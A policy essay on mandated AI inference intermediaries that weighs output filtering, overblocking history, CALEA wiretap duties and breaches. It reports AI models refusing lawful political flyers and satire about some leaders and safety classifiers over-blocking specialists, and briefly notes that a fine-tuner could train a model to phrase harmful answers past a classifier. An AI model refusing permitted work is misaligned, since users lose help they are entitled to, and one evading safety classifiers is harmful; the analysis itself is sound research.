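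Suppose the pharmacy pays a provider to fine-tune a model on its old customer-service conversations and host the result. The new model may refuse less often, but the provider can also run a separate classifier that blocks dangerous answers before they are sent. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change that classifier, so it still works. The provider can also limit the account's use or close it. According to Ansari, controls like these are outside the fine-tuner's reach unless the fine-tuner also controls the platform.

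The best technical argument for filtering outside the model is that the filter survives fine-tuning, and Ansari's table understates this. The table rates filtering inadequate against fine-tuners of medium and high capability, but it scores each control as a whole, so the rating doesn't reflect the outside components that survive. An intermediary's filter would consist entirely of such components. A malicious customer could still evade it by training the model to phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier doesn't recognise.

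The advantage disappears when the deployer hosts the model. If the pharmacy downloads the weights, it also chooses the software that runs them and can switch off any filter. The law could still order the pharmacy to keep the filter running, but enforcement would depend on the pharmacy's cooperation. Ansari finds that cloud platforms could use ten of the twenty controls as main instruments, more than a national regulator, an international agreement or industry self-regulation could. None of these ten would work on a model that runs outside the platform.

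### Who would find it hard to leave?

Some deployers would stay behind an intermediary because they could lose more than they gained by leaving. A hospital has a licence, inspectors and a building it can't move abroad. A bank has supervisors who already examine its suppliers, and public bodies and state schools usually buy software through auditable contracts. Few of them would risk being officially found to have hidden traffic from a regulator. Consistent with this, Ansari rates all seven enforcement controls adequate against a low-capability deployer, which is roughly what a small clinic would be if it tried to cheat.

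Whether an institution uses an intermediary depends on its size as well as on regulation. A clinic with no technical staff would buy whatever gateway its software supplier offered. A large bank could afford to run an open-weight model on its own machines, and a hospital might prefer to do so to keep patients' records in the building. This would be evasion only if the law prohibited it. A rule meant to cover these institutions would therefore have to apply to the use of AI, whether or not requests pass through an intermediary. The EU AI Act's logging duty for deployers works this way. Under such a rule, the clinic could conveniently comply by using a gateway, and the bank could keep its own records.

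Even an institution that obeys the rule can't control everything its members do. Universities are regulated too, yet Zhang and colleagues found the unofficial services in papers written by academics. A school can filter its own network but not a pupil's phone, and if a hospital blocks a chatbot at the nurses' station, nurses may still use it on their own devices.

The institutions least able to avoid an intermediary are mostly not the ones governments fear. Governments can already fine a hospital that misbehaves, so an intermediary would help more with mistakes. If a pharmacy's chatbot gave dangerous advice about ibuprofen, a reliable log would help investigators find which model had answered and how many other customers had received the same advice. A mandate limited to such institutions could be justified for this reason, and its cost would be easier to estimate because the number of organisations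 is known. It would do almost nothing about a criminal group that runs an open-weight model on rented machines.

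## How much legitimate use would a filter block by mistake?

Hospitals, pharmacies and the other institutions that would find it hardest to leave an intermediary send it almost only harmless requests, so their staff and customers would bear most of its mistakes. The number of mistakes depends on how often the filter misjudges a harmless request. How far its alarms can be trusted also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful.

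### A million false alarms a day

Suppose an intermediary handles a billion requests a day, fewer than the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in July 2025. Suppose also that one request in a million is harmful, and that the filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

1. A billion requests include 1,000 harmful ones.
2. The filter catches 950 of these and misses 50.
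3. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 requests, or about a million.
4. Of roughly 1,001,000 flags, 950 are right, which is just under 0.1%.

At two minutes per flag, human review would take about 33,000 hours a day, a full working day for more than 4,000 people. Each reviewer would read 240 flagged requests a day and find a real case about once every four or five days.

Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate. The share of flags that are right is then

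*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When harmful requests are very rare, about half the alarms are correct only if *f* is roughly as small as *b*. In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in a million. The table varies the two rates and keeps everything else the same.

| Base rate | False alarm rate | Harmful requests caught per day | Harmless requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are right | Review hours per day |
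|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 950 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 33,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95,000 | 1,000,000 | 9% | 36,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.1% | 475,000 | 1,000,000 | 32% | 49,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 950 | 10,000 | 9% | 365 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% | 65 |

The third row is close to a real case. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contained signs of suicidal thinking. About a third of the messages flagged by a filter for those signs would be flagged correctly, and the chatbot could respond by showing a helpline number, which does little harm to someone flagged by mistake. Nobody knows the base rate for serious attempts to build a weapon, but it must be far lower, and the natural response to a flagged message is to block it.

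An intermediary could raise the share of its flags that are correct by checking less traffic. Suppose it checked only a million requests a day, from accounts that already looked suspicious for some other reason, and that these included half of the harmful requests. It would catch 475 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so a third of its flags would be correct, and reviewing a day's flags would take 49 hours. But it would miss more than half of the harmful requests, and it would need a good reason to suspect those accounts. Narrowing the definition of harm, say from dangerous chemistry to recipes for nerve agents, is a less reliable approach. The filter would wrongly flag fewer requests, but fewer requests would count as harmful, so the share of correct flags would rise only if wrong flags fell by a larger proportion than correct ones.

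The arithmetic also leaves out that false alarms fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to block, such as a nurse who asks what dose of a sedative would kill an adult. If false alarms were spread evenly across requests, a person who asked ten questions a day would get one every hundred days, and a programming agent that made 2,000 requests a day would get two a day.

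### Why an intermediary would block too much

A filter usually scores each request and blocks those that cross a chosen threshold. If the law fines the intermediary for harmful requests it lets through, the intermediary will choose a cautious threshold. Legal scholars call the result collateral censorship, the suppression of lawful speech by an intermediary protecting itself from liability for what others say. Felix Wu, in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011), explains that an intermediary gains less from a piece of speech than the speaker does, so a penalty the speaker would risk can be enough to make the intermediary suppress it.

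Suppose the pharmacy's gateway company earns a tenth of a cent per request and faces a $100,000 fine if a harmful one gets through. It expects to lose money on any request with more than a one in 100 million chance of being harmful. The nurse's answer may be worth a dollar to her, but the company doesn't count that value. If the harm would also cost society $100,000, a rule that counted her dollar would allow requests with up to about a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. The company would therefore block some requests that are about a thousandth as likely to be harmful as the riskiest ones worth allowing.

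The fear of losing customers to a less strict competitor, however, discourages overblocking. A mandate would weaken that pressure, because the pharmacy would have to use some intermediary and every intermediary would face the same fine. Chinese chatbot companies already work under this imbalance. A law could penalise mistaken blocks too, but only if someone discovered them, and the record of web filtering suggests that they often go unnoticed.

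### Blocking the neighbours

A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet access providers to disable access to child pornography within five business days of notice, with criminal penalties for refusing. Providers mostly blocked whole network addresses or domain names, because their equipment could already do that, and so cut off every other site that shared them. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal court found that providers had blocked more than 1.1 million lawful sites to block fewer than 400 with illegal material.

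The plaintiffs had said that over 1.5 million innocent sites had been blocked. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the court before trial that more than 600,000 were still blocked. After a 13-day trial, the judge struck the law down as unconstitutional. According to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law* (2004), a press release from the ACLU, another plaintiff, the court also found the law ineffective against child pornography. Blocking too much made sense for the providers, because the law punished them for leaving a site up but not for taking down its neighbours.

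A German case shows how differently companies can carry out the same instruction. A district government ordered access providers to block foreign sites, including Stormfront, an American white supremacist forum. *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content* surveyed 27 of the providers and found that 12 left stormfront.org open. It also found that 58% blocked kids.stormfront.org, a separate site that the order did not name, and that all 27 interfered with at least some email.

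Researchers could measure overblocking by China's Great Firewall on a much larger scale because it also reacts to traffic from abroad. From April to December 2020, a system called GFWatch tested 534 million domain names by looking them up across the border and recording which lookups the firewall tampered with, according to The Record's *China's Great Firewall is blocking around 311k domains, 41k by accident* (2021). The researchers' own paper, *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), describes how they separated intended blocks from accidental ones by adding random letters before and after each censored name to find the shortest string that triggered the block. A rule against torproject.org, the website of an anonymity tool, also blocked mentorproject.org, because the second name contains the first.

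About 41,000 of the 311,000 censored names were blocked by accident in this way, and three short strings caused 15,000 of those blocks. The accidents were 13% of the blocked names but less than 0.01% of the names tested. So even with a very low false alarm rate, a substantial share of the blocks were wrong, although the firewall's targets were hundreds of times more common than the harmful requests in the first calculation. The count covers only accidental matches. The firewall also blocked the University of Colorado's computer science domain, including a site for course materials, while many Chinese students were studying remotely because of the pandemic.

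*GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) tested more than a billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023 and found that the operators of China's firewall had corrected much of the overblocking that GFWatch reported. Text-matching errors are fairly easy to correct once outsiders can measure them and publish the list.

### Football weekends in Italy and Spain

Italy and Spain block pirate football streams while the matches are on, which leaves little time for checking. Italy's system, Piracy Shield, started in February 2024. Copyright holders enter network addresses or domain names on a platform belonging to the communications regulator, AGCOM, and access providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the providers check the request first. In its first month, the system blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for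 many unrelated sites, and more than 40,000 of them became unreachable from Italy. In October 2024, a copyright holder's request cut off Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

AGCOM does not publish its list, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, used a leaked copy and checked its entries against two websites that report whether an address is blocked. The list held 10,918 network addresses from requests made up to June 2025, and 98.6% were still blocked. The researchers then searched domain name records for sites that depended on the blocked entries and found 7,114 names. They inspected the 1,931 that still answered by hand.

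The researchers classified 510 websites as unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites, and could not classify the other 804. One Italian marketing company was unreachable from Italy, and 19 Albanian sites disappeared together because they shared one address. A car mechanic, a nunnery and several shops had each lost one of the two servers that direct visitors to their sites. Blocks on 131 addresses caused nearly all of the 510 cases. The count of 510 is a lower bound, because the researchers included only websites that still worked and could not see every domain name.

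Sites blocked by mistake stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. Since October 2024, owners who can show that their site is legitimate have been able to ask for it to be unblocked, but they have to know about the block. A Portuguese hosting company discovered a problem only when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it replaced the blocked IP address without learning that Piracy Shield was the cause. Pirates had less trouble getting around blocks. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names that the researchers could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one IP address that was not on the list.

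LaLiga, the Spanish football league, and a broadcasting company owned by the telephone group Telefónica obtained the December 2024 court order behind Spain's blocks. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the effects between January and June 2026. OONI is a nonprofit whose volunteers run an app that tests which sites they can reach. OONI counted an address as blocked if more than 90% of connections from a Spanish network failed within an hour, while less than 1% failed from a comparison point in Frankfurt. It then looked up 9.2 million popular domain names to see which used the blocked addresses.

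The blocks affected 554,507 domain names, about 6% of the total. On most match days, blocking 4 to 20 IP addresses affected more than 400,000 names in a single hour. Cloudflare's main network accounted for 90% of the affected names, and one address at the website company Squarespace accounted for another 18,592. The affected sites included branches of Amnesty International, the Australian Senate and Australia's national register for people who want to stop themselves gambling. Most providers lifted the blocks soon after the match ended.

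A site counted as affected even if it was unavailable for only an hour, and many of these sites probably have few Spanish visitors. OONI began its domain lookups in May and used the earliest results to estimate the effects of earlier blocks. But volunteers could not test every address, so OONI will have missed some blocked ones. According to Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad*, Cloudflare, whose customers were affected most, sponsored part of the work, although OONI says it did the research independently.

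*¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026) reported in September that the blocking had resumed with the new season. One Saturday night it took down the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet brand (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*). In early December 2026, Spain's Constitutional Court refused to hear challenges from Cloudflare and a cybersecurity association, without ruling on their arguments (ADSLZone, *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga*, 2026).

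Blocking by address doesn't always do this much damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that well over half of all websites shared an address with at least ten others, but security companies' blocklists caused little collateral damage. A security company would lose customers if its list broke popular sites, while LaLiga loses nothing when the Australian Senate's website becomes unreachable in Spain. Time to check requests also matters. Sommese and colleagues note that France had few complaints while its regulator checked each request before providers acted on it, though France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocks. An AI filter that has to decide before the user gets an answer would have even less time than the 30 minutes allowed in Italy.

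### Filters that judged what was on the page

Schools and libraries in the United States have long used filters designed to classify pages by their content, not only by their addresses. Filter makers combine keywords, automatic sorting and human review. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) simulated teenagers' searches for health information and for pornography, then ran the results through seven filtering products at different levels of strictness. Six of the products were common in schools and libraries.

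| Setting | Pornography sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest blocked another 4% of the pornography and another 23% of the health information. The filters also blocked some health topics more than others. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms" and "gay". A school more worried about complaints over pornography than over missing health advice would tend to choose the strictest setting, even though it would block very little additional pornography.

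Congress had required libraries that took certain federal funds to install internet filters. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled against that requirement in 2002. The court treated the trade-off between overblocking and underblocking as inherent and reviewed several attempts to measure it. The government's own expert had found that between 6% and 15% of the pages blocked in the libraries he studied did not fit even the filter makers' definitions of sexual content. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2003, partly because an adult could ask a librarian to switch the filter off. A customer using a pharmacy's chatbot would have nobody on hand to ask.

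### Classifiers that read meaning

Supporters of AI filtering can fairly object that much of this history doesn't apply. The Spanish blocks hit the Australian Senate's website because of other sites at the same address, and nobody had looked at the Senate's site. A modern classifier is a language model, or part of one, and it reads the request. It can tell a question about safe sex from pornography far better than a product from 2002 could.

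The error rates that AI companies publish support this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters mainly target help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 prompts designed to trick the model, they cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of real conversations, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points. There was still a trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones, however. An earlier version had held up well against outsiders who spent around 3,000 hours trying to break it, but it refused too many harmless questions to be usable.

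Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, which is very low by the standards of earlier filters. The system runs a lightweight check on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. At a billion requests a day, it would still block about 500,000 harmless ones, and if one request in a million were harmful, about one block in 500 would be correct. Anthropic measured the rate itself, on its own traffic and for a narrow set of dangers. A law that also covered fraud, hacking, self-harm and fake nude pictures would need more classifiers. Ten of them, each wrongly blocking a different 0.05% of requests, would stop five million harmless requests a day.

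An average false-alarm rate across all traffic is also a poor guide to how often specialists are blocked, because most requests concern things like recipes, essays and ordinary code. A virologist or a professional security tester routinely asks questions that resemble misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes flagged normal content, and said it had halved such false alarms since May. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals prove their identity so that its safeguards interrupt their defensive work less often. An independent proxy could not easily copy this programme, because it usually has access only to the deployer's account.

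Sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it also makes mistakes less harmful. Anthropic let customers continue an interrupted Sonnet 4.5 conversation with the older Sonnet 4, and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, sent some requests to a weaker model automatically. A user with a harmless question then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. An intermediary's gateway could do the same. This works best when only a strong model could do serious damage. It would help a student whose biology homework set off the filter, but it would help much less with a security researcher, who may need the ability that the weaker model lacks, or with the sedative question, which nearly any model can answer.

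Understanding the sedative question is not enough to judge its danger, which depends on who is asking. A reviewer with the full text might judge it no better than the filter, and nobody could say afterwards how many of the filter's blocks had been mistakes. In the Italian case, by contrast, anyone who visited the nunnery's blocked site could see that it was not showing football.

### Refusing to criticise the king

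Political speech is easier to judge, because criticism of a government is lawful in most democracies whoever writes it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether AI models would help with it. The Board is an independent body that reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, and Meta made one of the models tested. In March 2026, the researchers gave ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of those places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish criticism of the authorities, and the other five, including Japan, Britain and the United States, do not.

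The researchers repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers. People labelled a sample for refusals and a classifier labelled the rest, which agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample. When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of the time for the five permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer criticising Donald Trump in all five attempts, and did the same for King Charles, but never wrote one criticising Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand.

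All of the requests were in English and came from an Australian network address, so the laws of China and Thailand did not apply to the person asking. Some models still cited those laws when they refused, while others cited a general policy against criticising world leaders that they did not apply elsewhere. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. The Board could not identify the cause of the pattern, which could be training data, the companies' safety choices or some mixture. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, which suggests that something other than local law plays a part.

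The researchers had switched off the cloud companies' optional content filters, so the test measured only the models' own refusals. It doesn't show how an outside filter would perform, and several of the models have since been replaced. The requests were also more sensitive than ordinary traffic, so the 14% rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. The result does show how far the rate for a lawful but sensitive subject can exceed the average. An intermediary's filter could not undo any of these refusals, because it receives the answer after the model has declined. It could only add its own, so either company could refuse the person who wanted the flyer.

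## What have built-in wiretap duties achieved, and at what cost?

A law could also require inference intermediaries to give the police access to what people ask. American telephone companies have had a similar duty since the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. It requires carriers to build networks that can deliver a customer's calls to the police under a court order, a capability known as lawful intercept. The police could already get such orders before the Act, which is meant to ensure that carriers have the equipment to carry them out.

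### What carriers must build

Police could once tap a phone by attaching wires to its line. Mobile phones, call forwarding and other new features made this harder. By April 1994 police had run into 183 technical problems of this kind, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). The most common, with 54 cases, was a lack of capacity for taps on mobile networks.

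Congress responded by requiring each carrier to be able to do four things:

- isolate one subscriber's communications, "to the exclusion of any other communications", and let the government intercept them as they happen
- provide call-identifying information, which shows where each call came from and went
- deliver both to a place outside the carrier's premises
- do all this without disturbing the customer's service or exposing anyone else's calls

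The government can't dictate a network's design or forbid a new feature, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. TIA, a trade association that helped write the standards, says Congress wanted "a narrowly focused capability" that protected privacy.

A carrier doesn't have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key. The Act also exempts private networks and information services, which it defines as ways of generating, storing, processing or retrieving information over telecommunications. A chatbot fits that definition closely, and most AI gateways probably would too, so Congress would need to pass a new law to put the same wiretap duty on them.

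Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for adapting equipment installed by the start of 1995. Carriers had to pay for most newer equipment themselves. The Act also let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) add services that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In August 2005 the FCC used this power to extend the Act to broadband access and internet telephony, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* explains. The Act still did not cover messaging apps.

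### From court order to delivery

Suppose the police suspect that someone is selling drugs by mobile phone. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, describe how a tap works on switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Other equipment differs in detail, but an American tap would go roughly like this:

1. An officer persuades a judge to issue an order for the suspect's number. It lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it.
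2. The officer presents the order to the phone company.
3. An employee enters the number into a program that manages taps. CALEA requires an employee to activate each tap, so the police can't start one alone.
4. The program passes the number to the switch, the computer that connects calls.
5. Whenever the suspect makes or receives a call, the switch copies the conversation into a second stream while the call continues normally.
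6. The copy travels to a police monitoring room, where officers listen and record.

The management program and the switch each keep a list of taps. If the switch's list contains a number that the program's list lacks, somebody may have started a tap illegally.

Many wiretap orders cover only metadata, meaning whom the suspect calls and when. These taps, called pen registers in American law, made up more than 90% of legal taps in the United States in 2009, according to Blaze's *Weaknesses in CALEA Wiretaps*.

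### What the police gained

The clearest gain was speed. Before CALEA, carrier staff and police officers both had to be at the switch, and intercepted data could take several weeks to arrive. By 2006, a New York police official could get a mobile phone tap running within a day. Carriers also benefited because they could set up every tap from one central office. These accounts come from interviews, and nobody measured the times systematically.

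After more than ten years and about $450 million, the FBI estimated that only 10% to 20% of fixed-line switches had working CALEA software, compared with about 90% of mobile switches installed since 1995. The Inspector General could not confirm these figures. States license carriers, so the FCC didn't know how many there were, and carriers had no duty to report whether they complied.

Much of the delay came from a dispute over the technical standard. The FBI set out its requirements in 1996. The industry published a standard the following year that left some of them out, and the two sides fought over the missing features before the FCC and in court until 2002. One carrier said these features made up 5% of what the police had asked for. The fund had also paid for software licences but not for activating the software, so some carriers waited for further payment. One had not activated it on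 any of its 1,900 older switches. Another asked for $170 million, nearly four times what remained in the fund.

The delay probably did limited damage, because almost 90% of taps by then were on mobile phones. Of the 57 CALEA taps that the FBI gave the auditors as examples, 23 had failed, none of them on a fixed line. Sixteen of the failures involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service that carriers had launched before anyone had built a way to tap it.

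Police complained most about price. A traditional tap cost them about $250 and one with CALEA features about $2,200, even though each tap now took the carriers less work. In a survey, 31 of the 82 agencies that conducted electronic surveillance said carriers' fees limited how many taps they ran. The carriers said they had to recover their investment. One mobile company had spent about $40 million on compliance and another about $14 million, and neither could reclaim it from the FBI.

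The two sides also disagreed about why the government, by 2006, had never asked a court to fine a carrier for failing to comply, though fines could reach $10,000 a day. An industry representative took this to mean that no carrier's failure had ever deprived police of important evidence. Local police said they didn't seek a wiretap order when they knew the carrier couldn't carry it out, and that one agency would have waited three months for a hearing. Both explanations may be partly true, and neither side had data that could settle the matter.

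### What the annual counts show

Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. That was 24% fewer than in 2024 and 58% fewer than in 2015, when they authorised 4,148. About half the applications named drugs as the most serious offence. By the end of the year, police had arrested 5,633 people as a result of wiretaps, and courts had convicted 503. Among the 804 orders with reported costs, installing and monitoring a wiretap cost $92,963 on average.

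Encryption now defeats many of these taps. Officials encountered it in 229 state taps and 296 federal ones, and could not read the messages in 486 of the 525. That is more than a quarter of all the taps authorised. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that state taps encountered encryption only seven times in 2015. The police case has therefore become stronger since. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) sets out the police argument that "warrant-proof" encryption keeps them from information they have legal authority to obtain.

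These figures don't measure how much crime CALEA has helped to solve. Police tapped phones before 1994, and the reports don't show which taps would have failed without the Act or which arrests police would have made anyway. An unreadable tap may still have delivered useful metadata. The count of encrypted taps also leaves out cases in which officers expected encryption and never applied for an order.

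The long decline in wiretaps also does not prove that the police need them less. They may have found other sources, such as messages stored on a seized phone, or given up on taps that encryption would defeat. Administrative changes can affect the totals too. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 1,157 taps in 2024, while clearing a backlog, and 416 in 2025.

The count in the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) leaves out foreign intelligence taps, taps that one party to the conversation consented to, and most pen registers. Prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the taps that judges reported. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder quotes a 2021 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which warned that every county prosecutor might interpret the reporting form differently.

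### Athens, 2004 to 2005

In the days before the 2004 Olympic Games, intruders planted software in three of Vodafone's mobile switches in Greece, and later in a fourth. The software used the switches' built-in tapping function to copy the calls of about 100 people to other mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, the mayor of Athens and civil rights campaigners.

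Vodafone hadn't bought Ericsson's program for managing taps, but a routine upgrade in 2003 had installed the function that copied the calls. The intruders could therefore start taps without leaving the usual record, and there was no list of authorised taps to check the switch against. Their software, about 6,500 lines of code, kept the tapped numbers in its own hidden memory and could turn off the switch's activity log.

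Ericsson discovered the intrusion by accident in March 2005, while investigating why some text messages had failed to get through since January. An update to the intruders' software had caused the fault. Vodafone removed the code at once, which probably warned the culprits before the police could trace the phones receiving the copied calls. Vodafone had kept one crucial log for only five days, and it later wiped others during an upgrade and destroyed visitor books on schedule. Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

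Security researchers had long argued that anyone who breaks into a network can use its wiretapping equipment for their own purposes, and the Athens case is their best evidence. In Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (2007), his colleague Blaze concludes that built-in interfaces become attractive targets. Another colleague, Steven Bellovin, agrees but puts more emphasis on good logs and procedures. Prevelakis and Spinellis also warn that blaming and penalizing the operator encourages companies to hide break-ins. Fining AI gateways for every breach could have the same effect.

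### When the target attacks the tap

The equipment can also fail the police. *Can They Hear Me Now?* (Sherr, Shah and colleagues, 2009) analysed the standard that American carriers use to deliver taps and found that a suspect with some technical skill could overload the narrow channel that carries metadata to the police without disrupting the suspect's own service. Taps at the same telephone office share this channel, so one suspect could also block records from other taps.

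Blaze, one of the researchers, knew of no criminal who had done this, but he objected that the government had required the standard in virtually every switch, apparently without a meaningful security analysis. The engineers had designed for ordinary conditions and had not allowed for a target who tried to defeat the tap. *Accountable Wiretapping* (2012) estimated that only three ordinary PCs could keep tamper-evident logs of all the CALEA taps then running in the United States.

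### Salt Typhoon and the records of surveillance

In the autumn of 2024 the US government disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The group breached at least nine companies, including AT&T and Verizon. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from the police.

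*Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that a senior FBI official told reporters the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but had not necessarily entered through them in every case. The attack is therefore weaker evidence than many critics of CALEA claimed when they cited it as proof that built-in access lets intruders in. The wiretap systems still made the breach worse, because a foreign intelligence service that sees the list of taps can learn which of its agents the Americans are watching.

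Most of the people affected had nothing to do with a wiretap. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that the hackers gathered records of who had contacted whom, mainly in the Washington area, and listened to calls or read texts in only a few targeted cases. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes, such as billing, and CALEA doesn't require them to store conversations. The hackers could therefore take years of metadata in bulk, but could intercept only calls made while they had access to the network.

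The police also store sensitive records. In February 2026 the FBI found that intruders had entered one of its unclassified systems, which held pen register data. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reports that they came in through a third party and exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Officials suspected China, though Nextgov/FCW could not confirm it. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) adds that the system also held personal information about the subjects of investigations.

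### Who has to keep the intercept system secure?

CALEA requires carriers to ensure that nobody can start a tap inside their switches without legal authority and an employee's involvement. On 16 January 2025, the FCC ruled that this obliges carriers to protect their networks against unlawful access and interception. The privacy group EPIC notes in *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) that the ruling covered how carriers manage their networks as well as the equipment they use. The FCC proposed detailed security rules at the same time.

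Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and on 20 November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew both the ruling and the proposed rules by two votes to one. The FCC (2025) called the earlier decision unlawful and ineffective, and said that carriers had shown stronger security during months of talks. The associations argued in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that fixed rules hindered quick responses to new threats. Gomez dissented, saying in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the attack had exposed how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

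The carriers' record before 2024 gives little reason to rely on voluntary effort, though they are right that a checklist can go out of date as hackers change their methods. Some of the weaknesses were already known. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the attack. His claim is hard to establish, since former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the reported weaknesses for reconnaissance but not to get in.

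### How an inference intermediary would differ

CALEA is a useful precedent for giving police access to AI requests, but a mandate to log or filter everything would go much further.

| | CALEA | Mandated inference intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Whose communications? | One subscriber's, after a court order | Every user's, if it filters or keeps a content log |
| What can an intruder take? | Calls made during the break-in, and any call records | Past prompts and answers, if it stores them |
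| Who must comply? | Telephone carriers, broadband and internet telephony companies | Potentially anyone who runs a model for others |
| What about encryption? | No duty to undo the customer's own | The operator must be able to read the text to filter it |
| What must the company judge? | Whether the order is valid | Whether each request is harmful |

A judge must approve a wiretap before it starts, whereas a content log records everyone's prompts in case some matter later. Lawmakers could instead follow CALEA and require intermediaries to record an account's prompts only after a court order. This would protect most users' privacy, but police would not get the prompts a suspect sent before the order, which are often what they want when they request chatbot records.

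Even a targeted order would be hard to keep narrow. A phone number usually belongs to one person or household, but the pharmacy's account carries questions from thousands of customers. Recording it to catch one suspect would expose everyone else's questions too. The intermediary could isolate the suspect only if the pharmacy passed on its customers' identities, which would create another sensitive record.

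Stored prompts would also make a break-in worse. The Salt Typhoon hackers obtained call records in bulk but conversations in only a few cases. If an intermediary kept content logs, an intruder could copy months of medical questions in one night. An intermediary that filtered requests without storing them would be more like a telephone switch, although someone who controlled it could still copy the traffic passing through, as the Athens intruders did.

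The number of companies would also be a problem. About 1,400 carriers applied for extra time in the FBI's first round of extensions in 2000, and regulators had no complete list of carriers, even though these were licensed businesses with a fixed physical presence. Running an open-weight model requires no licence, and a smaller model can run on a single advanced chip. A register of model hosts would probably miss many more companies than the telephone regulators did.

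Compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies. In 2006 one internet telephony company was paying an outside firm about $100,000 to build its intercept system, plus $14,000 to $15,000 a month and $2,000 per tap. The telephony company worried that its foreign rivals didn't have this expense. Small AI companies would probably hire specialists in the same way, which would give a few firms access to users' prompts from many competing services.

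AI companies also change their products faster than carriers did. The telephone industry took eight years to settle a standard for copying calls, which is much simpler than judging the purpose of a request to an AI model. Push-to-talk still reached customers before anyone could tap it. An AI law that fixed technical details would quickly become outdated, but one that left them to the industry could lead to a long dispute like the one between the FBI and the carriers.

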